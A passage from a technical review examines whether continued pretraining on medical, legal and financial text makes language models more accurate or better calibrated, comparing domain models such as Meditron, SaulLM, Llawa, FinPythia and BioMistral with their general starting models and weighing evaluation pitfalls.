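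Some of the raw-text models' losses also came from failing to answer in the required form. BioMedGPT-LM often refused to answer the clinical-note questions or wrote something irrelevant, and lost all eight comparisons. When the researchers restricted it to the answer letters and took the most probable one, it won four and lost three. Under the same restriction, Meditron-70B went from no wins and five losses on the knowledge tests to four wins and three losses. Two other models did worse under it, but across all the models the loss rate on knowledge questions without examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%. Continued pretraining seems to have damaged the models' ability to answer in the required form more than their knowledge of medicine.

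The results after fine-tuning fit this reading. The researchers trained both models in each pair on the same questions, adjusting only a small set of added weights. The medical models then won 14 of 26 comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none, and the raw-text models did best, winning 11 of 16. The average gain was 1.6 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues had found the same contrast between prompting and fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B. The text appears to teach the models a little medicine, but this didn't help with clinical notes, where 68 of the 75 comparisons after fine-tuning were ties.

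### How a shared prompt made earlier gains look larger

These results are much less favourable to medical models than most developers' own reports, and the choice of prompt explains a good part of the difference. A developer may try several prompts on a new medical model, keep the one that works best, and then use it for the general model too. The comparison then favours the medical model, even though both models get the same prompt, because that prompt was chosen to suit it.

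Jeong and colleagues reproduced this practice. With three examples and a separately chosen prompt for each model, Clinical Camel won none of its eleven knowledge comparisons and lost four. When the researchers gave both models the prompt that suited Clinical Camel, it won six and lost none. On one test, apart from the worked examples, the best prompts for the two models differed mainly in punctuation. One put asterisks around the word "Question" and an equals sign after it, and the other used hash marks and a colon.

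Omitting the significance test makes the problem worse. Raw accuracy scores are almost never identical, so a difference of a few questions counts as a win or a loss. With a prompt fitted to the medical model and no significance test, the medical models' win rate rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on knowledge questions without examples and from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes.

Earlier papers had these weaknesses to varying degrees. The ten models belong to seven series. Developers compared four of the series with their starting models, partly allowed for the effect of the prompt in two, and did not test for significance in any.

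### Recent medical models that do better

Evidence from 2026 is more favourable to medical adaptation. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 61 models on medical tests, 19 of which have checkable answers. Its scores are weighted mean win rates, which reflect how often a model beats the others, so a rise of 0.04 does not mean a gain of four points in accuracy. On the checkable tests, Google's MedGemma beat Gemma 3, the general model it is based on, by 0.378 to 0.321 at 4 billion parameters and by 0.502 to 0.461 at 27 billion.

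The other pairs are harder to interpret. AntAngelMed scored 0.552 against 0.517 for its starting model, Ling Flash 2.0, but a table in the same paper gives 0.489 and 0.487, which would mean almost no gain. Baichuan-M2 scored 0.552 against 0.500 for Qwen2.5 32B, but only Baichuan-M2 reasons at length before answering. Its successor, Baichuan-M3, scored slightly below its starting model on tests with checkable answers (0.598 against 0.603) and above it on open-ended tests (0.568 against 0.516), which other language models graded.

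The researchers gave every model the same prompt on each test, usually the one published by the test's creators. This avoids fitting the prompt to the medical model, but the prompt could still happen to suit one model better. They also gave no margins of error for their comparison of the pairs. On the other hand, they noticed in early trials that medical models often ignored formatting instructions, so they wrote a grader that accepts a letter, the text of the answer, or both. Jeong and colleagues used stricter scoring, which marks more of these answers wrong and may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies.

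MedGemma also outscored Gemma on a very different kind of test. Yang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*, gave models 1,089 published case reports in stages, with images, and scored each diagnosis from 0 to 2. At 4 billion parameters, MedGemma scored 0.485 and Gemma 0.435. At 27 billion, the scores were 0.606 and 0.591, and MedGemma had no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology. Both smaller models got 2.48% of the diagnoses completely right, so MedGemma's gain at that size came entirely from partly correct answers.

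None of this shows that training on raw text makes answers more accurate. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) classifies MedGemma as trained by fine-tuning on example answers, then by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct or preferred answers. If so, MedGemma's gains come from the kinds of training that, according to the tuning explanation, cause overconfidence. The paper lists Baichuan-M2 under continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so its gain has at least three possible causes. The classification does not include AntAngelMed or Baichuan-M3.

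### Fully Open Meditron and the weaker starting models

*Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026) used a different method from the earlier Meditron models. It fine-tuned six general models on medical questions and answers and added no raw text. Some of the questions come from eight public datasets, but about 64% of the corpus is synthetic. For that part, a language model wrote new exam questions and clinical cases, as well as questions based on 46,469 clinical guidelines.

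The table shows each model's average score on five medical tests, starting with the weakest model.

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 9B | 31.9 | 42.7 | +10.7 |
| Apertus 8B | 35.6 | 48.4 | +12.8 |
| Apertus 70B | 47.2 | 53.8 | +6.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 48.3 | 53.2 | +4.9 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 50.7 | 51.4 | +0.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.6 | 58.6 | +1.1 |

For OLMo 2, the paper reports a starting average of 51.5 and a gain of 1.65, but the five scores in that row average 48.3, so the table uses the recalculated figures. With this correction, the weaker models gained clearly more than the stronger ones. The gains for EuroLLM 22B and Gemma are about as large as the margin of error of roughly 0.8 that the paper gives for each average.

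Much of the advantage for the smallest models comes from one test, PubMedQA, where the answer is "yes", "no" or "maybe". Apertus 8B rose from 37.6% to 75.6% on it, which accounts for 7.6 points of its 12.8-point overall gain. A score of 37.6% is little better than guessing among three options, so the model was probably getting the question format wrong. The training corpus includes PubMedQA's practice questions, which would have corrected this. The pattern is almost reversed on MedXpertQA, a harder test that the researchers kept out of training. The two smallest models gained 2.0 and 1.3 points on it, while Apertus 70B and OLMo 2 gained 4.6 and 4.9.

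The researchers also retrained Apertus 70B with one component of the corpus removed at a time. Without the guideline questions, its average rose slightly, from 53.8 to 54.3, so the guidelines did not improve accuracy, at least in question form.

In another measurement from the same paper, MedGemma averaged 60.7 and Gemma 3 27B averaged 57.6. Most of the gain came from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where MedGemma scored 86.1 and Gemma 76.2. MedGemma did slightly worse than Gemma on PubMedQA and on HealthBench, which grades open-ended answers against criteria written by physicians. A medical model can therefore look better or worse than its starting model depending on how many exam questions the average includes.

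### German medical text and the gap to larger models

The strongest recent evidence for training on raw medical text comes from work in German. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small model trained on extra medical text could compete with a general model more than three times its size. The text came from FineWeb2, a public collection of web pages. A language model labelled about 260,000 German pages as medical or not, and a small classifier trained on those labels then picked 7.3 million medical pages out of 428 million.

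They continued the pretraining of three instruction-tuned models on this text for two passes, about 22 billion tokens for Qwen2.5 7B. To restore the models' ability to follow instructions, they then merged each one with its starting model, using a variant of weight averaging that follows a curve between the two sets of weights rather than a straight line.

As a control, which most studies of this kind lack, they also trained a second copy of Qwen2.5 7B on the same amount of randomly chosen German web text. Only 0.89% of those pages were medical. The table gives average accuracy on four medical tests in German.

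| Model and added text | Start | After added text | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, medical | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random German | 59.1 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B, medical | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

The medical text roughly halved the gap on exam questions between Qwen2.5 7B and the unadapted 24-billion-parameter model, from 12.9 points to 6.7. On open-ended questions, where OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini judged pairs of answers, Qwen's win rate against the larger model rose from 0.09 to 0.31, but the larger model still won most of the time. The larger model's own exam scores also rose with extra text, but in the judged comparison it lost to its starting version after merging.

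Random German text, used as a control, raised Qwen's average by 2.6 points and medical text raised it by 5.8, so the choice of medical pages accounts for about 3.2 points of the gain. Each average has a standard error of around 1.6. If the errors are independent, the difference is about 1.4 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce. On the German version of MedQA, the model with random text scored slightly higher than the one with medical text, 53.2 against 52.6. All models received the same kind of one-example prompt, so the problem of unequal prompts could affect these figures too.

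GPT-4.1 also checked the answers to 216 open-ended questions for faults. After adaptation, it flagged far fewer answers from the 7-billion-parameter models as overconfident or as self-contradictory. This would fit the scarcity version, but the comparison covers only the starting models and the merged ones, so it can't separate the effect of medical text from the effects of more German text and of merging. A judge also has less reason to call an answer overconfident when the answer is right.

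### Whether general models already contain the medical text

The gains in English may be small because the general models had already been trained on the added text. Jeong and colleagues note that nearly all the medical models in their study used PubMed as their main source, and that open text collections often used to train general models already include it.

If this is right, gains should shrink as general models improve, because newer models have usually been trained on more text. Gains were indeed smaller for newer or stronger starting models. After fine-tuning, the medical models made by training Llama 2 on raw text won 9 of 12 knowledge comparisons, while the OpenBioLLM models, built from the newer Llama 3, won 3 of 8. The German gains before merging were 6.6 points for the weakest starting model, 5.8 for the middle one and 1.6 for the strongest.

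But Fully Open Meditron shows much the same decline without any raw text, so overlap between old and new text can't fully explain it. Strong models may gain less from any kind of training because the questions they still get wrong are the hard ones.

If this explanation is right, gains should be larger where public medical text is scarce, and the German results fit that. They also suggest that training on repeated text can help. The German pages came from a public web crawl that the general models' developers may well have used already, yet scores still rose, perhaps because medical text now made up a larger share of the models' training data.

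It is plausible that general models have already absorbed the public medical literature in English, but the evidence is indirect. Researchers could test this more directly with Apertus and OLMo 2, whose developers, unlike most, publish their training data. They could search that data for a set of medical articles, then compare a model trained further on only the missing articles with one trained again on those already included. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used these models but tested only question-and-answer training on them.

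### Using accuracy to judge the pretraining explanation

Accuracy is most useful as a check on whether the added text taught the model anything. The text taught Meditron and similar models only a little, which limits what their confidence can reveal. If medical text raises a model's accuracy by 1.6 points and leaves its confidence unchanged, its overconfidence gap shrinks by only 1.6 points. MedQA has 1,273 test questions, so an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Testing the model with and without the added text on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, but a change this small would still be hard to detect on a single test. Finding no change in Meditron's confidence would be only weak evidence against the scarcity version.

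Accuracy is even weaker evidence about the register version. A model could learn to write like a guideline without learning any new medicine, and its exam scores would then stay flat while its wording became more confident. The ties that Jeong and colleagues report therefore don't count against this version.

The models with the largest gains are poor tests of either version. Fully Open Meditron and MedGemma improved by training on example answers, and MedGemma also improved through reinforcement learning, so a change in their confidence could just as easily support the tuning explanation. Even the raw-text models' wins after fine-tuning show only that continued pretraining prepared them to learn from questions.

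The two German versions of Qwen2.5 7B are a better starting point than Meditron and Llama 2, which differ in the amount of training as well as its subject. Doll and colleagues trained both German versions from the same model, with the same number of added tokens and the same settings, and varied only whether the text was medical. Comparing the probabilities that the two unmerged versions give their answers would show whether medical text affects confidence in a way that other text does not.

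## Whether more legal or financial text makes answers more accurate

General models may gain little from English medical text because their developers probably used most of it already. In law and finance, they may be more likely to lack the facts that a lawyer or an analyst needs, because legal rules differ between countries and financial facts go out of date. If the scarcity version of the pretraining explanation is right, added text should improve accuracy more in these fields than in medicine. Most of the scores come from 2023 and 2024, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. The scores no longer show which models are best, but they are still evidence about the effect of the added text.

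### SaulLM-7B and Mistral 7B

Colombo and colleagues tested SaulLM-7B mainly on LegalBench-Instruct, their revision of LegalBench. LegalBench is a collection of legal reasoning tasks based on American law. In some of the original tasks, an answer was correct only if its first word was the expected "Yes" or "No", so a small model that began with a preamble scored badly. In the revision, they removed the worked examples from the prompts, because the examples seemed to distract models of this size, and told the model to give only the answer.

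They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each possible answer. If 90% of the correct answers are "No", a model that always says "No" has 90% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

| Model | Instruction tuning | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SaulLM-7B | None | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Meta's own | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral AI's own | about 0.55 |
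| SaulLM-7B | General instructions only | 0.59 |
| SaulLM-7B-Instruct | General and legal instructions | 0.61 |

Guessing on a yes-or-no task gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, so the two models below 0.4 probably gave many answers in a form that didn't count.

SaulLM-7B-Instruct beat the best Mistral-Instruct model by 6 points. It still led by 4 points when its developers left out the legal instructions, which suggests that most of the gain came from continued pretraining. But Mistral AI tuned its model on different general instructions, and some of the 4 points could come from that difference. Tuning Mistral 7B on SaulLM's general instructions would have shown how much of the 4-point lead came from pretraining.

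SaulLM-7B-Instruct did better than Mistral-7B-Instruct on four of the five kinds of task: issue spotting (identifying the legal question that a set of facts raises), rule recall, interpretation, and rhetorical understanding (recognising the part a passage plays in a legal argument). It did worse on conclusion tasks, where the model must apply a rule to facts and reach a result. For example, the model must say whether a telemarketer violates the Telemarketing Sales Rule by telling a customer that a frisbee costs $10 and then charging $12.

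Colombo and colleagues say the loss occurred because these tasks need deduction more than legal knowledge, and they suggest adding mathematics to the training data. Another possible explanation is that Mistral 7B lost some of its reasoning ability while training on 30 billion tokens of legal text. In either case, the resulting model could recall legal rules more reliably but apply them less reliably. If its confidence rose on both recall and application, it would be more overconfident when applying the rules.

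On the three legal subjects in MMLU, SaulLM-7B-Instruct scored 3 to 4 points higher than the best other model of its size. Two of these subjects have only 110 and 120 questions, so at an accuracy of about 60%, each score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. Only the lead in professional law, which has about 1,500 questions, is much larger than chance would produce.

The legal text improved prediction only slightly. On contracts, decisions, bills and court briefs that appeared after Mistral 7B's release, median perplexity fell from 9.20 for Mistral 7B to 8.69 for SaulLM, equivalent to a fall in log loss from 2.22 to 2.16 per token. Mistral 7B could apparently predict legal prose fairly well already, so comparing it with SaulLM provides limited evidence about the effects of a shortage of legal text.

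### The larger SaulLM models

In *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B*, Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) did build the missing control for their larger models. They gave Mixtral-54B the same instruction and preference tuning as SaulLM-54B, but no legal pretraining. Continued pretraining on legal text improved the LegalBench-Instruct score by about 7%. This is closer to a matched pair of full assistants than any comparison with Mistral AI's ready-made chat models.

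The two models still differ in more than legal text. The developers made mathematics 5% of the pretraining mixture to avoid the weak reasoning of SaulLM-7B, and included two large instruction collections and some general chat data. Any of these could account for part of the 7%. The developers also note that most of their legal text came from public sources that the Mixtral models had probably seen, so it may have helped mainly because it made up a larger share of the training data, as may have happened with the German medical pages.

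Both SaulLM models beat their ready-made Mixtral counterparts and the May 2024 version of GPT-4. The win over GPT-4 is now only of historical interest, and it shows the value of the whole training process more than that of the legal text. Preference tuning improved results on between 37.5% and 100% of the tasks, depending on the kind of legal reasoning.

### A legal model for Taiwan

Evidence from Taiwan is much less favourable. In *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2025) started with TAIDE, a chat model based on Llama 3 8B with 43 billion tokens of extra training on Traditional Chinese. They continued its pretraining for one pass over about 107 billion tokens. Taiwanese law supplied 56 billion of these, and German law, which has strongly influenced Taiwan's, supplied 41 billion. The other 10 billion included knowledge graphs and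 Buddhist scriptures. They used the scriptures because legal Chinese resembles Classical Chinese. They then tuned the model on general and legal instructions and called it Llawa.

Bllawa and Blawstral were made without adding any raw legal text. Bllawa is Llama 3 8B Instruct and Blawstral is Mistral Nemo Instruct, each fine-tuned briefly on legal examples.

The tests were 662 four-option questions from bar and judicial exams, 242 harder multiple-choice questions from a law journal, and 1,854 cases from court symposiums, where judges debate an unsettled point. For each symposium case, the model had to pick the final position. GPT-4o also graded essays on 40 criminal law questions against reference answers. The table gives the scores as percentages.

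| Model | Legal training added | Exam | Journal | Symposium | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAIDE | None | 24.9 | 33.5 | 51.4 | 77.6 |
| Llawa | Raw text and instructions | 28.6 | 33.5 | 53.1 | not tested |
| Llawa after preference tuning | Raw text, instructions and preferences | 24.5 | 28.5 | 43.9 | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 38.8 | 38.8 | 51.6 | 68.3 |
| Bllawa | Legal examples | 36.6 | 32.6 | 52.2 | 51.4 |
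| Mistral Nemo Instruct | None | 27.2 | 31.0 | 51.3 | 74.3 |
| Blawstral | Legal examples | 37.8 | 37.2 | 56.5 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 53.9 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 80.9 |

Llawa gained 3.6 points over TAIDE on the exam, nothing on the journal questions and 1.7 points on the symposium cases. The exam gain is about 1.5 standard errors if the two scores are independent, and the symposium gain is about one, so chance could explain both. A second version of Llawa, tuned on general instructions and then legal ones, gained less than half a point on the exam and lost 3.3 points on the journal questions.

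The paper's abstract says that continued pretraining enhances legal knowledge without improving every task. These scores only weakly support even that claim. They also can't isolate the effect of the raw text, because Llawa had legal instruction tuning that TAIDE lacked. TAIDE was a poor starting point as well, scoring no better than guessing on the exam and 14 points below Llama 3 8B Instruct. A small gain may mean that the text contained little useful law, or that TAIDE could not apply what it had learned to a multiple-choice exam.

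Preference tuning made Llawa worse on all three tests. The version in the table used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Chen and colleagues used the reference answer as the preferred one and Llawa's own answer as the rejected one. They suspect that this choice, overfitting or poor settings caused the decline. Llawa's accuracy on the symposium cases fell by 9 points. Tuning would have made it more overconfident on those cases if its confidence fell by less, but the study measured only accuracy.

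The essay scores follow a different pattern from the exam scores. TAIDE did no better than chance on the exam, yet its essays scored almost as high as GPT-4 Turbo's. Brief tuning on legal examples raised Blawstral's exam score by more than 10 points but lowered its essay score by 12. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests a possible reason from medicine. In small models trained on German medical text, scores from language models used as judges made most of their eventual gain after about 1.7 billion tokens, while exam accuracy needed about 3.5 billion to make the same share of its gain. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, but factual quality kept rising. The difference in speed is not conclusive, since it rests on six models (p = 0.06), but it is a reason to distrust a judged score as evidence of legal knowledge.

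### BloombergGPT and models tuned for finance

BloombergGPT, the best-known financial model, is the hardest to learn from because it has no counterpart trained without the financial text. Cost is an obvious reason. *ASDA* (2026), a paper on adapting models to finance without retraining them, puts BloombergGPT's training at about 1.3 million GPU-hours. Training a control model of the same size on the same number of tokens would have taken about as many again.

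Researchers have compared BloombergGPT with models that differ from it in many ways. The survey *Large Language Models in Finance* (2023) reports that models fine-tuned for finance beat it on most of the financial tasks for which their developers published results. One of these models, FinMA-7B, is LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on about 136,000 instruction examples and has about a seventh of BloombergGPT's parameters.

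BloombergGPT is a base model, while its rivals had practised answering financial questions before the test. Their scores therefore don't show whether 363 billion tokens of financial text helped less than 136,000 instruction-tuning examples. BloombergGPT may also have lost points for answering in the wrong form, as the raw-text medical models did. FinMA's success is evidence that instruction tuning helps. Comparing FinMA with LLaMA-7B would measure the effect of that tuning, not of raw financial text.

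Comparisons with ChatGPT and GPT-4 have a similar flaw. Both are assistants with instruction and preference tuning, and OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size or training text. If GPT-4 does better on a financial task, the reason could be its size, its tuning or the financial text in its training data. A better result from BloombergGPT would be more informative because size and tuning probably favour GPT-4, but it would still not show how a similar model trained on other text would have done.

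The two larger SaulLM models received nearly the same training, but the larger of them did at least as well as the other on 75% or more of the tasks in every category. Adding parameters can therefore produce gains that could be mistaken for the effect of training on professional text.

Djagba and Younoussi Saley (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Financial Applications*, review earlier work and conclude that financial models often beat GPT-4 on specialised tasks such as sentiment analysis and numerical reasoning, while GPT-4 is generally stronger at broader reasoning. Their own evaluation of FinMA only partly supports this, because FinMA did well at sentiment analysis and classification but struggled with numerical reasoning, identifying the names of companies and people, and writing summaries. Sentiment analysis and classification have few allowed answers, so a model can improve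 at them by learning the format and the labels. Calculating a figure from a company's accounts requires reasoning that neither extra vocabulary nor practice with labels provides, much like the conclusion tasks on which SaulLM-7B did worse.

### Financial models with a closer counterpart

*Efficient Continual Pre-training for Building Domain Specific Large Language Models* (Xie, Aggarwal and Ahmad, 2023) provides a better test of financial text. It compares Pythia, a general base model, with FinPythia, the same model after continued pretraining on financial text, using five worked examples in each prompt. The two models differ only in that added training.

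FinPythia did better on three of the four tasks: judging the sentiment of sentences from financial news, classifying headlines, and recognising names. It did worse on FiQA, another test of sentiment in financial text. A general improvement in financial knowledge should have helped with both sentiment tests, so the difference may come from their labels or the worked examples. In all four tasks the model labels a text it is given, and none requires it to recall a fact about finance, so these scores provide little evidence about the scarcity version.

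This pair also provides more direct evidence about scarcity. FinPythia with 6.9 billion parameters learned about financial events after 2021, which Pythia's original training text did not cover. If Pythia invents an answer about a 2022 merger and FinPythia gives the right one, scarcity caused the error. We would still need to check whether Pythia gave its invented answer a high probability, as the birthday example shows.

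A newer model, FinLLaMA, is Llama 3 8B with continued pretraining on more than 52 billion tokens of financial text. According to *Multimodal Financial Foundation Models (MFFMs)* (2025), it beat Llama 3 8B on several financial tasks. Llama 3 8B is a much fairer comparison than GPT-4, but FinLLaMA could still have done worse on other tasks, as FinPythia did.

Fine-tuning a model on a field's own questions can make it less accurate in that field. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) describes an effort to improve financial reasoning with about 379,000 examples, most of them synthetic. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model lose some of its existing financial ability. Merging the tuned model's weights with the original's reduced the loss, as did self-distillation, in which a model learns from answers it generated itself. Similarly, in Taiwan, Bllawa did worse than Llama 3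 8B Instruct on both multiple-choice tests after training on legal examples.

Preference tuning has also had better results in finance than in the Taiwan case. The 2025 review reports that it greatly reduced made-up content in FinTral, a financial model based on Mistral 7B. So the effect depends on which answers the training rewards, and rewarding accurate ones may reduce fabrication.

### Portuguese law, medicine and accounting

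The best-controlled evidence comes from Brazil. In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining the Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Their study, like the German study of medical text, included a control trained on general text in the same language.

The researchers began with 58 billion tokens of Portuguese web pages. GPT-4o scored a sample of the pages from 0 to 5 for legal, medical or accounting content, and a small classifier trained on those scores rated the rest. The researchers then took the highest-rated pages in each field to make three collections of 8.4 billion tokens. Every page in the legal collection scored above 3. Medical and accounting pages were so rare that the researchers had to accept scores as low as 1.4 and 1.0, so much of that text is only loosely related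 to its field.

Each model then trained on 58.7 billion tokens in total. The specialised versions went through their collection seven times, while the general version went through the whole set of pages once. There were 16 models, four at each size, and all versions of a given size used the same amount of computation.

The test questions came from recent Brazilian professional exams, with 478 from the bar exam, 368 from the exam for doctors trained abroad, and about 200 from the accountants' exam. The researchers measured the perplexity of the right answer letter rather than accuracy. This perplexity is one divided by the probability the model gives to that letter, so a probability of 0.5 gives a perplexity of 2, and 0.25 gives 4. They averaged it over all the questions.

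The specialised models had lower perplexity than the general ones in all three fields and at every size. The general models did better on 1,527 questions from Portuguese exams in other subjects, so cleaner text alone does not explain the specialised models' advantage. Legal, medical and accounting text helped more with questions in those fields than with others, as expected if the models had learned something specific to each field.

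Malaquias Junior and colleagues found that the benefit of specialised text did not shrink as models got larger. In law it stayed about the same from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and in medicine and accounting it seemed to grow. They had expected it to shrink, since larger models have room to learn general and specialised material together. Among the German medical models, by contrast, the strongest starting model gained the least accuracy. The two results may not conflict, because the studies used different measures and the strongest German model came from a different family and had 24 billion parameters.

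Perplexity depends on both accuracy and confidence. Suppose two models each answer two questions, getting one right and one wrong. The first gives the correct letters probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, so its perplexities are 1.67 and 3.33, averaging 2.5. The second gives them 0.98 and 0.02, so its perplexities are 1.02 and 50, averaging about 25.5. Both models are 50% accurate, but the second's average is about ten times as high because it was very confident in its one wrong answer.

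A specialised model could therefore have achieved its lower perplexity by getting more questions right, by being less sure of its wrong answers, or both. If the scarcity version is right, legal text should do both. The result gives that version some support, but an average of this kind doesn't show how much of the improvement was in accuracy or whether the overconfidence gap narrowed.

The general models reached their lowest perplexity on the legal exam after about 54 billion tokens at both the smallest and the largest size, so they were still improving near the end of their single pass. The specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters needed 33.6 billion tokens, or four passes over the legal text, while the one with 14 billion parameters needed only 12.6 billion, or one and a half passes.

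Malaquias Junior and colleagues interpret the early minimum in perplexity as a sign that larger models learn more from each specialised token. The 14-billion-parameter legal model, the largest, may also have reached its minimum early partly because it began to overfit early. It had its best score after one and a half passes through the training text and did not improve on it in another five and a half. Larger models memorise repeated text more easily, and memorisation tends to produce the confident errors that raise perplexity most. Tracking the loss on held-out legal text, as Hernández Cano and colleagues did for Meditron, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

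The reported scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each model's best checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training) using the same exam questions they used to report the results. Both the general and the specialised versions had this advantage, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them. But a developer who trained a legal model for all seven passes and released the final version might get a less accurate or more overconfident model than the best checkpoint.

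## Whether domain text changes the probabilities a model gives its answers

The perplexity scores from the Brazilian exams mix accuracy with confidence, so they can't show whether specialised text made a model less overconfident. Testing that requires comparing the probability a model gives its chosen answer with how often the answer is right, both with and without the extra text. Such measurements seem to be rare. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, note that statistical guarantees of reliability have had little attention for models that continue pretraining on domain text. The comparisons below all come from medicine, and the results could differ in law and finance.

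Multiple-choice questions make a model's confidence easy to measure. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and researchers keep only those for the option letters and rescale them to sum to one. Suppose a model gives 0.30 to A, 0.10 to B, 0.05 each to C and D, and the remaining 0.50 to other tokens, such as the first word of an explanation. Rescaling gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, so the model's confidence in A is 0.60. This ignores the half of the probability that went to other tokens, so a model that has partly lost the ability to answer in letters, as sometimes happens after training on raw text, can still appear fairly confident.

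### BioMistral and Mistral 7B Instruct

Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024) make the closest comparison in *BioMistral*. They continued pretraining Mistral 7B Instruct on 3 billion tokens from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research papers. They chose that amount so the model could go through the text about one and a half times in their 20 hours on a French supercomputer. Meditron's corpus was more than fifteen times as large. Nearly 99% of BioMistral's documents were in English.

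They tested both models on ten sets of medical questions, first with three worked examples in the prompt and then after fine-tuning them on practice questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first row is the average for six medical subjects from MMLU.

| Test | Mistral 7B Instruct, examples | BioMistral, examples | Mistral 7B Instruct, fine-tuned | BioMistral, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
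| MMLU medical subjects | 53.4 | 56.6 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| MedQA, four options | 42.3 | 44.4 | 42.0 | 50.6 |
| MedQA, five options | 34.5 | 37.4 | 40.9 | 42.8 |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 42.8 | 43.9 | 46.1 | 48.1 |
| PubMedQA | 72.2 | 37.6 | 75.7 | 77.5 |
| Average of all ten sets | 51.2 | 50.3 | 55.9 | 57.3 |

With worked examples, BioMistral did better on eight of the ten sets, but its score on PubMedQA fell by almost half. Its average was slightly below Mistral's. Without PubMedQA, it would have been 2.8 points higher.

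The loss on PubMedQA probably has little to do with medical knowledge. Each question comes with the abstract of a research paper, and the model must answer "yes", "no" or "maybe". Labrak and colleagues attribute the drop to hallucination caused by the imbalance among the three answers. They also tested compressed copies of BioMistral, which store each weight in fewer bits. One 4-bit copy scored 61.7% on PubMedQA and another scored 22.4%. Rounding the weights can't add medical knowledge, so BioMistral must have given different answers nearly equal probabilities on many questions, and small changes were enough to switch its choice. Fine-tuning also removed the problem.

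For the calibration tests, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo translate all ten sets into seven languages but left the worked examples in the prompts unchanged, apparently in English. The table gives ECE in percentage points, averaged over the ten sets. The merged model combines BioMistral and Mistral 7B Instruct in equal parts, using the same curved form of weight averaging as the German medical models.

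| Language | Mistral 7B Instruct | BioMistral | Merged model | Meditron-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 16.6 | 13.9 | 14.8 | 10.5 |
| Chinese | 18.1 | 19.7 | 16.8 | 10.0 |
| French | 16.8 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 8.2 |
| German | 18.0 | 15.2 | 15.8 | 9.7 |
| Portuguese | 16.6 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 7.2 |
| Russian | 17.6 | 15.2 | 16.1 | 9.1 |
| Spanish | 16.7 | 14.0 | 15.4 | 8.2 |

BioMistral had a lower ECE than Mistral in six languages and a higher one in Chinese. Averaged over all seven, ECE fell from 17.2 to 15.2 points.

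ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but the accuracy scores make overconfidence more likely. Both models averaged about 40% or less on the translated questions. If confidence is the rescaled probability of the chosen letter, it can't fall below 25% on a question with four options. On such questions, a model that is right 40% of the time can be underconfident by at most 15 points but overconfident by as much as 60. Labrak and colleagues report that the two models were about equally accurate on the translated questions, so the fall in ECE probably means that BioMistral was slightly less confident in its answers, by roughly two points.

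The scarcity version of the pretraining explanation predicts this result, but the order of training could also explain it. BioMistral received its medical text after instruction tuning, and instruction tuning made calibration worse in the models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested. Continued pretraining brings back the log loss, which rewards calibrated probabilities, so three billion tokens of any ordinary prose might have undone some of the tuning and lowered ECE by two points. Training a second copy of Mistral 7B Instruct on the same amount of non-medical text would show whether the medical content mattered.

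The merged models fit this second reading, though only loosely. Labrak and colleagues merged the two models in three ways, each with equal shares. The curved average, shown in the table, had an ECE of 15.5 points across the seven languages, slightly above BioMistral's. The other two methods produced 17.1 and 17.4, about the same as Mistral's 17.2. Moving the weights back towards the tuned model lost some or all of the improvement, but it also diluted the effect of the medical text, so the scarcity version predicts the same result. The curved average was the most accurate of the three in English, at 55.4%, five points above BioMistral, so better accuracy did not come with better calibration here.

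A difference of two points is also small compared with the noise in this measure. ECE adds up absolute distances, so chance errors in different confidence groups can't cancel out. One of the ten sets, on medical genetics, has only 100 questions. If a perfectly calibrated model put 20 of its answers in each of five confidence groups, chance alone would typically put each group's accuracy 5 to 9 points away from its confidence, and the ECE would be well above zero. Both models' scores contain this error, so the difference between them is more reliable than either score, but Labrak and colleagues give no margin of error for it. The seven languages are also not seven independent tests, because they all use the same questions.

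ECE results in English would be the most useful, since almost all the added text was in English. The paper's discussion mentions an improvement in English too, but its ECE table has no English column. This matters because BioMistral's accuracy on PubMedQA fell sharply only in English. BioMistral and Mistral scored about the same on the translated questions. If BioMistral stayed as confident on the English questions as Mistral had been, its overconfidence gap on that set would have widened by almost 35 points, enough to cancel small improvements on several other sets.

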